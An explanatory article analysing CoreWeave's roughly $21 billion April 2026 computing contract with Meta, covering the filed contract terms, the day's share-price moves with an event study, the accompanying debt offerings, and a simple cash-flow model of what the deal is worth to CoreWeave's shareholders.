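# How markets reacted to CoreWeave's $21 billion deal with Meta in April 2026, and what such contracts say about AI demand

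## What did Meta agree to buy from CoreWeave?

On 9 April 2026 CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence, announced that Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, would pay it about $21 billion for capacity through December 2032. Both companies' shares rose that morning before the market opened, when trading is usually light. Investors were arguing over whether AI spending had outrun demand, and a contract this large and long looked like evidence on that question. How strong that evidence is depends a lot on what Meta promised, and on what conditions.

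### The two companies

CoreWeave was founded in 2017 and has traded on the Nasdaq exchange since March 2025. It is a neocloud, one of the newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Customers remotely use the graphics processing units (GPUs) in its data centers, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $5.13 billion for 2025, up from $1.92 billion the year before, and a net loss of $1.17 billion after $1.23 billion in interest expense. At the end of the year, it was running data centers with a little over 850 megawatts of power and had contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts, so most of its planned capacity was not yet running.

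The same results put CoreWeave's revenue backlog at $66.8 billion, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay in future and that the supplier has not yet earned. CoreWeave's version of the number has two ingredients. Most of it, $60.7 billion, is what accountants call remaining performance obligations: services that customers have ordered under contract and CoreWeave still has to provide. The other $6 billion or so consists of further amounts that CoreWeave estimates it will earn under committed contracts. All of it depends on CoreWeave delivering the service. (The backlog has since doubled, to $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026, according to the summaries of company filings in Equibles' *CoreWeave, Inc. · Documents*.)

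Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and no other customer reached 10%, according to the company's annual report as quoted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, an anonymous wiki. Meta was therefore still a fairly small source of revenue when it signed the new order.

Meta is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run computing infrastructure on the largest scale, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Meta (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $201 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, and capital expenditure (capex) of $72.2 billion. Capex is the money a company spends on long-lived assets, which for Meta are mainly data centers, chips and power equipment. Meta planned capex of $115–135 billion for 2026. Three weeks after the CoreWeave announcement, it raised that range to $125–145 billion, citing higher component prices and the cost of data centers for future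 years (Gerut, 2026). In July, Meta (2026) narrowed the range to $130–145 billion.

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, has given two reasons why the company rents computing capacity as well as buying so much equipment. In January, on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li listed contracting for cloud capacity among the ways Meta keeps "long-term flexibility" to adapt as the market develops. In April, on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), she told analysts that Meta was signing cloud deals that would come online during 2026 and 2027, which would let it "scale more quickly" while it also expanded its own data centers. The most important use Li named for this capacity was inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Meta wants to offer AI agents to billions of people, and every request to an agent takes computing power.

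Meta's commitment runs to the end of 2032, but the flexibility argument makes more sense when the contract is compared with building a data center. A company that builds a data center and fills it with chips owns both for as long as they last, and bears the loss if the chips age badly. Under this contract, CoreWeave owns the equipment and bears the risk of what it will be worth in 2033.

Renting also changes how Meta accounts for the spending. Meta includes payments to outside cloud companies in its running expenses, which it forecast in January at $162–169 billion for 2026. The payments to CoreWeave should therefore come on top of Meta's capex plan. CoreWeave makes the capital investments needed to supply the computing. In 2025 it spent $10.3 billion on property and equipment, about twice its revenue.

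### The filing of 9 April

The order itself is not public, but CoreWeave published a press release and a Form 8-K, which American listed companies use to report significant events between quarterly reports. Nearly everything outsiders know about the terms comes from one paragraph of the 8-K.

According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the two companies signed an order form on 31 March, nine days before the announcement. The order form specifies particular services under a master services agreement from December 2023, which sets the general rules for every order Meta places. CoreWeave reported the order under the heading for "other events" rather than the one for new material agreements, presumably because the master agreement already existed.

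Meta signed the deal on the last day of its first quarter. Li told analysts that cloud deals and infrastructure purchases had raised Meta's contractual commitments by $107 billion that quarter. Li did not name CoreWeave, but if the $107 billion includes the whole order, the order makes up about a fifth of it.

Meta "has initially committed to pay" approximately $21 billion, in the filing's words. That sum covers two things:

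- access to new computing capacity, through 20 December 2032;
- additional capacity under an earlier order form, through 10 April 2032, which Meta gets by exercising an option it already held.

The press release mentions only a single agreement through December 2032, not the second item, the option. Such an option gives the customer a right to take more capacity later, normally on terms agreed in advance. So part of the $21 billion came from Meta exercising a right it already held, possibly at an older price. CoreWeave has not disclosed how the sum divides between the two items, or which earlier order contained the option.

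The word "initially" allows for the amount to change, and the two companies can also amend orders by mutual agreement, according to the filing. CoreWeave used the same word about Meta's previous large order, but described that commitment as "up to approximately" $14.2 billion. The April filing omits "up to", which may mean the new sum is firmer, though CoreWeave has not explained the difference.

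Meta's commitment depends on CoreWeave meeting requirements for delivery and service availability, so Meta does not owe the $21 billion unconditionally. Either side may also terminate the master agreement, or any order under it, for cause.

According to the press release CoreWeave (2026) issued the same day, Meta will use the capacity to expand inference. CoreWeave will spread the capacity over several unnamed locations and include some of the first installations of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, a newer generation than the GB300 machines in Meta's previous order.

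### When Meta has to pay, and when it can leave

Analysts usually describe contracts like this one as take-or-pay, meaning the buyer must pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave says in its annual report that its committed contracts are "typically" take-or-pay, but the Meta order is not described that way in either the 8-K or the press release. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is better evidence. CoreWeave filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 30 September 2025, with some passages blacked out.

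Under the agreement, Meta reserves the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of computing equipment and pays the fees in its order form. It may not withhold those fees or set them off against money that CoreWeave owes it. If CoreWeave ends the agreement because of a breach by Meta, Meta owes all the fees for the rest of every order's term. CoreWeave may then rent or sell the equipment to somebody else, but must deduct what it earns from doing so from the amount Meta owes.

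Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Meta stopped paying with $10 billion of fees still to come, and that CoreWeave found new customers who paid $6 billion for the same machines. Meta would still owe $4 billion. If demand for AI computing had collapsed by then and nobody wanted the machines, Meta would owe the full $10 billion. The clause protects CoreWeave best in exactly the situation it has most reason to fear, as long as Meta can pay. (Meta held $81.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025.)

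"Cause" has a narrow meaning in the agreement. It covers a material breach that the other side has not repaired within a notice period, and it covers insolvency. Repeated failure to pay lets CoreWeave terminate without offering another chance to repair the breach. The body of the agreement gives neither company a right to walk away simply because it has changed its mind. There are a few other exits:

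| What happens | Who may end the contract | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Meta commits a material breach and does not repair it, or becomes insolvent | CoreWeave | Meta owes all remaining fees, less what CoreWeave earns from reusing the equipment |
| CoreWeave commits a material breach and does not repair it, or becomes insolvent | Meta | CoreWeave refunds fees that Meta has prepaid for the remaining term |
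| An event outside CoreWeave's control interrupts or delays the service for long enough | Meta | CoreWeave refunds prepaid fees, and Meta owes nothing for leaving |
| A direct competitor of one party takes over the other | The party whose competitor made the purchase | The agreement's body has no specific rule |
| A third party claims that the service infringes its intellectual property | CoreWeave, for the affected order, if it chooses not to change or license the service | CoreWeave refunds prepaid fees |

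Late delivery is the more practical worry, since CoreWeave has to build or equip much of the capacity it has sold. The body of the master agreement contains no delivery dates and no penalty for missing them. Any such terms would be in the order form, which takes precedence over the master agreement if the two conflict.

The terms in the body are fairly lenient toward CoreWeave. They excuse delays caused by circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control, including a regional shortage of adequate power. That example is significant because CoreWeave's own annual report warns of strained local electricity grids. If such an event continues, Meta can stop paying for the services it is not getting after one set period and leave altogether after another, but CoreWeave has redacted the length of both. Until the first period ends, the ban on withholding fees seems to require Meta to keep paying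 for capacity that was already running. Meta should owe nothing for capacity that CoreWeave has never delivered, under the delivery condition in the 8-K.

If the order form sets dates, a delay that is CoreWeave's fault would presumably breach it. Meta could then give notice, wait out the repair period and terminate. The agreement generally rules out claims for lost profits and the cost of replacement capacity, so Meta would have trouble recovering much more than its prepaid fees, and CoreWeave's main penalty for being late is not getting paid.

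Meta also agreed to use the service only for its own business and not to rent it out to others without CoreWeave's written approval. So if Meta ends up with more capacity than it needs, it has no automatic right to sublet the excess and recover part of the cost.

Under the agreement, neither company may transfer its rights without the other's consent, but Meta may not reasonably refuse if CoreWeave moves an order into an approved affiliate to finance it. CoreWeave routinely borrows through subsidiaries that hold the equipment and the customer contracts, and it was raising several kinds of debt the week of the announcement.

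### From $14 billion to $35 billion

The April order was Meta's second very large order from CoreWeave in just over six months. In late September 2025, Meta had committed to pay up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, attributed that order to Meta's experience with earlier contracts. "They loved our infrastructure," he told Bloomberg (*CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand*, 2025).

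The two orders add up to $35.2 billion, which matches the $35 billion total that CoreWeave gave for its Meta contracts, as reported in Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026). CoreWeave evidently counts the option money as new. If the September figure of "up to" $14.2 billion had already included the optional capacity, the true total would be lower than the sum of the two orders.

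The new deal runs from 2027 to 2032 (Fortune, 2026). Spread evenly over those six years, $21 billion comes to $3.5 billion a year, which is about 68% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue and less than 2% of Meta's. The September order adds at least $2.3 billion a year on average, if Meta pays the full amount between the signing and the end of 2031. On these rough figures, Meta would pay CoreWeave about $5.8 billion a year in the late 2020s, more than CoreWeave's total revenue in 2025.

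The real payments will not be this even. CoreWeave recognizes revenue from a committed contract in equal portions over the contract period, starting only once the capacity is available, and new data centers tend to open in stages. The optional capacity also ends eight months before the rest. If no machines were ready until January 2028 and the total stayed the same, the average would be $4.2 billion a year over five years. The order form determines whether the total would stay the same after such a delay or Meta would pay for fewer months.

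That document would also settle most of the other open questions. CoreWeave has not disclosed how many chips Meta will get, how much power they will use, what Meta pays per chip per hour, where the machines will be, or when each batch is due. The master agreement treats prices and order terms as confidential. Customers with committed contracts often pay part of the fee in advance, but there is no public figure for what Meta prepaid on this order, if anything. Without the number of chips or the hourly price, an outsider cannot tell whether $3.5 billion a year buys a lot of computing cheaply or a modest amount at a high price.

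## How did the shares move, and how much of the move was due to the deal?

On 9 April, CoreWeave closed up 3.49% at $92, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 9* (2026), and Meta closed up 2.6% at $628.39, according to Stock Alarm (2026). Before the market opened, Singh (2026) had reported similar gains for Reuters in *Meta, CoreWeave deepen AI cloud partnership with fresh $21 billion deal*, with CoreWeave up 3.4% and Meta up 2.1%. Meta's shares rose a little after the announcement and stayed roughly at that level, but CoreWeave's trading that day was much more unusual.

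### The day's prices

Reporters quoted very different premarket prices for CoreWeave that morning, before the regular session opened at 9:30 in New York. Singh's figure differs from those in *CoreWeave stock rises as $21B Meta AI cloud deal boosts outlook* (Ananthu C U, 2026), Maliarenko (2026) and *CRWV Stock Reverses Gains After Expanded $21B Deal With Meta* (Jain, 2026). After the open, *CoreWeave Doubles Down on Meta, Data Center Partnership* (Martin, 2026) and a later version of Singh's Reuters story both reported CoreWeave trading below its previous close. The table combines these figures with the daily prices in Stoculator's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV) NASDAQ* (2026). All changes are from the 8 April closing prices of $88.90 for CoreWeave and $612.42 for Meta.

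| When on 9 April | CoreWeave | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket | more than +8% at the peak | | Jain |
| Premarket | +7%, then slightly less | +2.1% | Maliarenko |
| Premarket | up to +4.7% | +1.8% | Ananthu C U |
| Premarket | +3.4% | +2.1% | Singh |
| First trade of the session | +1.7% | +2.4% | Stoculator, Stock Alarm |
| About 10:20 | −0.5% | +2.1% | Martin |
| Later in the morning or close to it | −3.4% | +2.4% | Singh, later version |
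| Lowest price of the session | −4.6% | +1.7% | Stoculator, Stock Alarm |
| Highest price of the session | +6.8% | +4.1% | Stoculator, Stock Alarm |
| Close | +3.5% | +2.6% | Stoculator, Stock Alarm |

A premarket price is the price of the latest trade, and because few people trade before the open, one fairly modest order can move it by a percentage point or more. ChartExchange's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock* (2026) lists about 249,000 CoreWeave shares traded before the open on 1 May, less than 1% of the day's total of about 27 million. The gain of more than 8% that Jain reported would have meant a price of about $96. CoreWeave never got that high in the regular session on 9 April, so anybody who bought at the premarket peak ended the day with a loss.

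So Singh's 3.4% matched the closing gain by luck. Between the two, CoreWeave fell to $84.81 and rose to $94.96, a swing of about $10 on a share worth about $90. (The later version of Singh's story happens to have the same number with the opposite sign, so a reader could have learned from Reuters that CoreWeave was up 3.4% or down 3.4% on the same announcement.)

About 65 million CoreWeave shares changed hands, two and a half times the three-month average of 26.1 million that The Motley Fool gives. Investors were clearly reacting to something, but volume alone can't show which news it was or whether they liked it. Some of the trading probably had little to do with the value of the contract. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them hoping to buy them back for less, had bet against 18.8% of the shares available for trading, according to Martin, and a jump in the price can push them to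 buy in a hurry. Martin also counted more than 57,000 call options traded in the first hour, about double the usual number. A call option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and the most popular ones that morning would pay off only if CoreWeave rose above $95.

### Taking out the market

Most shares rose on 9 April. The S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 0.61%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, gained 0.83%. So CoreWeave's shares would probably have risen somewhat even without the announcement.

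Economists deal with this problem by means of an event study. They estimate what a share would normally have done on the day, given what the market did, and subtract that from what it really did. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

Beta is a measure of how strongly a share tends to respond to the market. A share with a beta of 2 has typically risen 2% on days when the market rose 1%, and fallen 2% on days when it fell 1%. (The full version of the formula also subtracts the share's average drift on days when the market is flat, but over one day that is usually small enough to ignore.)

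Nobody knows CoreWeave's beta very precisely. At the start of May, ChartExchange calculated it as 3.41 over six months, 2.95 over one year and 2.36 over two years. CoreWeave had traded for only 13 months by then, so the "two-year" figure can include only about one more month of data than the one-year figure, and that month apparently shifts the estimate by 0.6. All three figures also include the days around the announcement, which a proper event study would leave out. ChartExchange doesn't name the index it used.

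Trying several betas is therefore more honest than picking one. The dollar amounts below are based on 525.7 million shares of all classes, the count on the cover of the annual report that CoreWeave (2026) filed in March. On that count, the whole company was worth about $46.7 billion at the close on 8 April.

| Assumed beta | Rise the Nasdaq's gain would predict | Abnormal return | Abnormal return in dollars |
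|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.7% | $1.2 billion |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.8% | $0.9 billion |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.0% | $0.5 billion |

CoreWeave's shares rose $3.10 that day, adding about $1.6 billion to its market value. The general rise in the market accounts for a quarter of that gain if CoreWeave's beta is 1 and about 70% if it is 3. Published betas are all above 2, so the lower half of the table is more realistic.

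The choice of index also matters. Using the S&P 500 instead of the Nasdaq, with a beta of 3, leaves 1.7%. The Nasdaq is an imperfect benchmark for that day because Amazon and Meta both carry a lot of weight in it, and Amazon rose 5.6% for company-specific reasons. If the same AI optimism lifted Amazon and CoreWeave, subtracting the Nasdaq's gain also removes a little of the effect being measured. A basket of other neoclouds would be a better comparison.

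### How big is a normal day?

An abnormal return of 1.8% is small for CoreWeave, though it would be large for an electric utility. Over the 22 sessions before the announcement, CoreWeave's daily returns had a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical day's return lies from the average) of about 5.2%, based on Stoculator's closing prices. On 11 of those 22 days, the share moved up or down by more than the 3.49% recorded on 9 April.

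Option traders were also expecting swings of that size. An option is worth more when the share is likely to move a lot, so option prices reflect the volatility that traders expect. AlphaQuery's *CoreWeave Inc. (CRWV)* (2026) put this implied volatility at 92.6% a year on 6 April, or about 5.8% a day after dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. The share's actual volatility in March was higher, at 111.6% a year or 7% a day, according to Options Analysis Suite's *CRWV Options History* (2026).

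The abnormal return should strictly be compared with the usual size of CoreWeave's other abnormal returns, which are smaller than the share's total swings because the market causes some of those swings. Suppose the market accounts for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in CoreWeave's daily returns, which is a generous assumption. The remaining standard deviation is then about 3.7%, so an abnormal return of 1.8% is about half a standard deviation. Researchers usually require about two standard deviations to call a result statistically significant, which here would be an abnormal return of more than 7%.

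The same numbers give a 95% range of about −5% to +9% for the effect of the day's company news. That is between a loss of $2.5 billion in CoreWeave's market value and a gain of a little over $4 billion, so the event study can't show whether the news of 9 April was good or bad for CoreWeave's shareholders.

This is mostly a limitation of applying the method to one volatile share on one day. Event studies are much more powerful when they average over hundreds of similar announcements, because the noise tends to cancel out. Even if the Meta contract added $3 billion to CoreWeave's value, which would make it a very good contract, this test would miss the effect more often than not.

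CapEdge's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Share Price* (2026) gives Meta a beta of 1.31, so the Nasdaq's gain predicts a rise of 1.1% and leaves an abnormal return of 1.5%. Meta's shares are steadier than CoreWeave's, but they had had a volatile month, with a daily standard deviation of about 3.2% over the same 22 sessions. Meta's abnormal return, like CoreWeave's, was therefore about half a standard deviation.

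### The other news

Even a large abnormal return would only show that something specific to the company had happened. Investors learned a lot of other things that week, and one would have to rule those out before attributing the return to the contract.

The day before the announcement, American shares had one of their best days in a year because the United States and Iran had agreed to a two-week ceasefire. *US STOCKS-Wall Street ends sharply higher on US-Iran ceasefire* (Culp and Agarwal, 2026) reported gains of 2.5% for the S&P 500, 2.8% for the Nasdaq and 6.3% for chip stocks. CoreWeave rose 4.3% that day, less than the 5.6% that a beta of 2 against the Nasdaq would predict.

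The gains on 9 April are measured from the close on the 8th, so they exclude the rally of 8 April. But the ceasefire kept moving prices. According to CommBank's *US stocks rise and oil prices trim gains on hopes for ceasefire* (2026), US shares opened lower on 9 April because investors feared the truce was already in trouble, and recovered after Israel's prime minister authorized direct talks with Lebanon. CoreWeave also fell in the morning and then recovered. A share with a beta of 3 moves about three percentage points for each point the market moves, so some of CoreWeave's turnaround from −4.6% to +3.5% was probably due to diplomacy.

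The early fall in the market also makes the premarket gains a little more impressive than they look. Ananthu C U noted that futures on the main American indexes were edging down while CoreWeave was up as much as 4.7%. Before the open, at least, the market can't explain why CoreWeave was rising. (It is a pity that the cleanest reading in this respect comes from the hours with the least reliable prices.)

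On 8 April Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the expensive team it had assembled after its previous model, Llama 4, disappointed. Meta reported that Muse Spark beat leading rivals on several benchmarks and could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026). This mattered because investors had worried that Meta was falling behind in AI despite spending enormous sums on it. Meta's shares were up 8.0% at 12:30 that day, according to Briefing.com's *Meta moves higher on AI unveiling* (2026), and closed up 6.5%. Given the shares' beta of 1.31, the ceasefire rally explains about 3.7 points of the closing gain. That leaves 2.8 points for everything else, and Muse Spark is the obvious candidate.

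Muse Spark may still have affected Meta's shares on 9 April, a day after its release. In theory investors price public news immediately, but they need time to try a new model and revise their forecasts. QOSHE's *Meta Stock Climbs 2.5%* (2026) attributed that day's rise to Muse Spark and the ceasefire.

Researchers who suspect leaks or slow reactions often measure the abnormal return over several days, for instance from the day before an announcement to the day after. Here, that window would also include the effects of the ceasefire and Muse Spark on the day before, and of another large CoreWeave contract on the day after. CoreWeave's shares also jumped 12% on 31 March, when Meta signed the order, but Meta's rose 6.7% that day, which suggests a broad rally rather than a leak about this one contract.

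### Meta gained more than the contract is worth

For Meta, comparing the rise in market value with the size of the contract is more convincing than the event study. CapEdge lists about 2.52 billion Meta shares, so the company was worth roughly $1.54 trillion on the evening of 8 April. The premarket rise of 2.1% added about $32 billion, and the gain had reached 2.6%, or about $40 billion, by the close. Both amounts are larger than the $21 billion Meta is to pay under the whole contract.

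The deal is unlikely to have made Meta $32 billion more valuable. For that, the capacity would have to be worth about $53 billion to Meta, two and a half times what it is paying. Meta would also have to be unable to get anything comparable elsewhere, because a deal adds value only to the extent that it beats the alternatives, and neither condition seems plausible. Even the abnormal return of 1.5% comes to more than $23 billion, which still seems too much to attribute to the deal.

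The best counterargument is that investors could have learned something about Meta from the deal that matters more than the capacity, such as that Meta expects people to use its AI products far more than they do now. But a rental bill averaging $3.5 billion a year adds little information, because it is small next to the capex of up to $135 billion that Meta had already announced for 2026.

Meta's shares move 3.2% on a normal day, which changes the company's market value by about $49 billion, more than twice the total price of the contract. Even if CoreWeave had promised Meta the capacity for free, an outsider could not have reliably detected the effect in one day's share price.

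Meta's shares fell by as much as 1.9% on 30 September 2025, when CoreWeave announced an earlier $14.2 billion order from Meta, Bloomberg reported. If renting from CoreWeave were worth tens of billions of dollars to Meta, Meta's shares should have risen on both occasions.

### Why did CoreWeave rise less than on other deals?

CoreWeave's own gain of $1.6 billion easily passes the dollar test, since it is less than 8% of the revenue in the contract. Its small size needs explaining, because CoreWeave's shares had risen much more on a smaller Meta order, and they rose much more the next day, when it announced that it would supply Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

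| Announcement | Stated value | CoreWeave's highest gain in the session | Gain at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 30 September 2025 | up to $14.2 billion | 15.9% | about 12% |
| Meta, 9 April 2026 | about $21 billion | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Anthropic, 10 April 2026 | undisclosed | 15% | 10.9% |

In September, CoreWeave's shares were up 10% before the open (Capital Brief, *CoreWeave shares jump 10% on USD14b Meta deal*) and reached $141.90 during the day (Sirota, 2025, *CoreWeave shares soared 16% after the $14 billion deal with Meta*). That peak and the month-end price of $136.85 in Digrin's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV)* (2026) suggest a closing gain of about 12%, or more than $14 a share, compared with $3.10 in April.

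The reported gain after the Anthropic announcement also depended on the time of day. *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares rise* (Sophia, 2026) reported that the shares were up about 4% in early trading. Reuters later changed "rise" to "surge" in the headline and raised the figure to more than 13%. CoreWeave closed at $102, up 10.87%, while the Nasdaq gained 0.35%, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Aktie*. With a beta of 2, that leaves an abnormal return of about 10.2%. This move does stand out from the noise, at nearly three times the 3.7% standard deviation used above.

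CoreWeave and Anthropic did not publish the price of their agreement. Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, would only call it a "multibillion-dollar contract" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude*, 2026). So investors responded more strongly to a contract of unknown size than to one for $21 billion, and the headline amount evidently doesn't drive these reactions. A share price should respond to the part of the news that is both profitable and surprising, and that part may have been small on 9 April for a few reasons.

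Investors may have been expecting a deal like this. Those following the September order could have known that Meta held an option on more capacity (probably the one it exercised in April), because CoreWeave had disclosed it in a filing and Sirota mentioned it in her report. Meta had also been open about wanting more computing power. CoreWeave's shares had gained 29% in the six sessions before the announcement, perhaps because investors were anticipating good news, but a volatile share could also rise that much in a market recovery. This explanation is plausible but hard to quantify, since nobody published a forecast of Meta's next order.

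The difference probably has little to do with Meta already being a customer. Investors may find a repeat order less exciting than a new customer, and the Anthropic deal fits that explanation. But Meta had been a customer since 2023, and the shares still rose 12% after the September deal. The April order also made CoreWeave less dependent on any one customer. Intrator told CNBC, as Maliarenko reported, that no single customer would now account for more than 35% of sales, whereas Microsoft had been providing two-thirds of revenue.

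The new debt is the best-supported explanation. On the morning of the Meta announcement, CoreWeave also said it planned to sell $3 billion of convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, and $1.25 billion of ordinary bonds. News of convertible notes tends to lower a company's share price because existing shareholders may end up owning a smaller part of the company, and because the funds that buy such notes often sell the shares short as a hedge.

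The timing fits reasonably well. Judging by the order of its press releases, CoreWeave announced the Meta deal first, then the bonds, and then the convertible notes. Singh's story reporting the 3.4% gain already mentions both debt offerings. The 7% and 8% gains may date from before investors had taken in the borrowing plans, although Maliarenko and Jain don't say when they saw those gains. After the market opened, CoreWeave's shares fell below their previous close, while those of Meta, which had the same contract but no new debt, stayed up.

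CoreWeave also announced $2 billion of convertible notes on 8 December 2025, that time without a big contract on the same morning. Its shares fell by as much as 7% in premarket trading, according to Bloomberg's *Coreweave Shares Fall on $2 Billion Convertible Note Deal* (2025). The April convertible offering was 50% larger, not counting the ordinary bonds. But 7% was the low point of a lightly traded premarket session, and borrowing looks less worrying when a customer has just agreed to pay for the equipment.

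Hedging by banks can have the opposite effect. CoreWeave planned to spend part of the money on capped calls, a kind of option that limits how much the notes dilute existing shareholders. In its release on the notes, CoreWeave warned that the banks selling it those options might buy its shares around the time it set the notes' terms, which could raise the share price. Such buying could have helped the recovery on the afternoon of 9 April or added to the jump on the 10th.

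By 10 April investors also knew that CoreWeave had raised about $3.5 billion from the convertible notes and increased the size of the bond offering because of heavy demand (Estrada, 2026, *Tens of billions in days*). Part of the 10.9% rise that day could therefore be due to relief about the debt rather than to Anthropic. It could even be a delayed response to the Meta contract, once it was clear that CoreWeave could raise money to build the capacity.

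If the debt did hold the shares down, the contract was worth more to CoreWeave's shareholders than the closing price suggests. Assuming a beta of 2, the contract and the debt together raised the share price by 1.8%. The contract therefore added 1.8%, or $0.9 billion, if the debt had no effect; 4.8%, or $2.2 billion, if the debt took 3% off the share price; and 8.8%, or $4.1 billion, if the debt took off the full 7% seen in December. The 8.8% gain is close to the highest reported premarket gain. These estimates ignore the noise, which is larger than most of them, but they suggest roughly that investors could have valued the contract at between 4% and 20% of the $21 billion Meta had agreed to pay.

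## What is a $21 billion contract worth to CoreWeave's shareholders?

The $21 billion is revenue, and CoreWeave will spend most of it on chips, buildings, electricity, staff and interest before its shareholders get anything. A rough calculation of the contract's cash gives a result near the bottom of the 4–20% range implied by the share price, or below it, and small changes in the assumptions can make the result negative.

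### Where the money goes

CoreWeave spends most of the money before it earns any. The steps are roughly these:

1. CoreWeave puts the customer contract into a subsidiary, which borrows against it. The usual instrument is a delayed-draw term loan, which the borrower draws in stages as it builds.
2. The subsidiary buys servers full of Nvidia chips and installs them in data centers, most of which CoreWeave rents.
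3. Once the capacity works, CoreWeave starts billing Meta.
4. Meta's payments go into a restricted account. Running costs and administrative fees come out first, followed by interest and loan repayments. The parent company gets what remains, monthly or quarterly, as long as the subsidiary is meeting the loan's conditions.
5. When the contract ends, the subsidiary should have repaid the loan, and CoreWeave owns a lot of six-year-old chips.

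CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* calls the fourth step a "waterfall". Shareholders are paid last, so they keep whatever is left if costs are low and take the first loss if costs are high.

### A simplified model

CoreWeave hasn't disclosed what the equipment for this order will cost, what margin it expects, or how long the equipment will take to pay for itself. Its annual report contains enough information for rough estimates of all three.

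Depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads an asset's price over its expected life, can be used to estimate the equipment cost. In 2025 CoreWeave recorded about $2.3 billion of depreciation and amortization on its servers, networking gear and software, and it assumes its technology equipment lasts six years. Multiplying the two implies that it had roughly $13.8 billion of equipment in use on average. Its revenue that year was $5.13 billion, so it used about $2.70 of equipment for each dollar of yearly revenue. At that ratio, $3.5 billion a year from Meta requires about $9.4 billion of equipment.

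A loan that CoreWeave signed in March gives a second estimate of the equipment's cost. The lenders agreed to provide up to $8.5 billion against Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). At that ratio, about 45 cents of debt per dollar of contract, a $21 billion contract would support $9.4 billion of debt, which matches the first estimate exactly only by coincidence. Such loans normally cover only part of the purchase price, so $10 billion is a reasonable round number for the equipment.

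The estimate of running costs starts with CoreWeave's 2025 operating expenses of $5.18 billion. Of that, $2.45 billion was depreciation and amortization and $0.63 billion was share-based pay, both non-cash expenses. The remaining $2.09 billion, for rent, power, staff and head office, was 41% of revenue.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.5 billion a year, 2027–2032 | $21 billion spread evenly |
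| Equipment | $10 billion, all bought at the start of 2027 | The two estimates above, rounded up |
| Running costs | $1.4 billion a year | 40% of revenue, close to the 2025 figure |
| Loan | $10 billion at 6% | Roughly the rate on the March loan |
| Repayment | All cash left after running costs and interest | Simplification |
| Value of the chips after 2032 | Zero | Deliberately cautious |
| Advance payments by Meta, and taxes | None | CoreWeave has not disclosed any advance payment |

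Meta's $3.5 billion less $1.4 billion of running costs leaves $2.1 billion a year, so the equipment pays for itself in 4.8 years before interest. With interest, it takes most of the contract:

| Year | Debt at start ($ billion) | Interest | Repayment | Debt at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10.00 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 8.50 |
| 2028 | 8.50 | 0.51 | 1.59 | 6.91 |
| 2029 | 6.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 5.22 |
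| 2030 | 5.22 | 0.31 | 1.79 | 3.44 |
| 2031 | 3.44 | 0.21 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| 2032 | 1.54 | 0.09 | 1.54 | 0 |

In the final year, CoreWeave finishes repaying the loan and has about $0.46 billion left over. That is about 2% of the $21 billion, and shareholders have to wait until the end of 2032 for it.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. A minus sign means that CoreWeave still owes that amount when Meta stops paying.

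| Change | Cash left at the end of 2032 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | +0.5 |
| Interest of 7% | 0.0 |
| Interest of 8% | −0.5 |
| Interest of 9.75% | −1.4 |
| Interest of 16% | −5.5 |
| Equipment costs $9 billion | +1.9 |
| Equipment costs $11 billion | −1.0 |
| Running costs are 28% of revenue | +3.4 |
| Meta pays 10% of the contract in advance | +1.0 |
| Billing starts six months late, with the same end date | −0.9 |
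| Billing starts a year late, with the same end date | −2.3 |
| The chips stop working after five years and Meta stops paying | −1.6 |

The running-cost assumption is the most doubtful. The 40% includes a share of CoreWeave's spending on sales, research and head office, and one more order from an existing customer may add little to that spending. The company's "cost of revenue", which mainly covers the data centers themselves, was only 28% of revenue in 2025. At 28%, the same contract leaves $3.4 billion.

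The March loan is some evidence for the cheaper figure. Repaying $10 billion in equal installments over six years at 6% takes $2.03 billion a year. With running costs at 40%, the contract's cash covers that 1.03 times, and with running costs at 28%, 1.24 times. The loan agreement requires the borrower to maintain coverage of at least 1.15 times, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the loan. Lenders would hardly have signed up for a loan that was going to fail its own test. So either the direct costs of these contracts are well below 40%, or CoreWeave is putting in a good deal of other money alongside the loan. (Customers' advance payments could be some of it. CoreWeave had $8.2 billion of deferred revenue, mostly money received for services it had yet to provide, at the end of 2025.)

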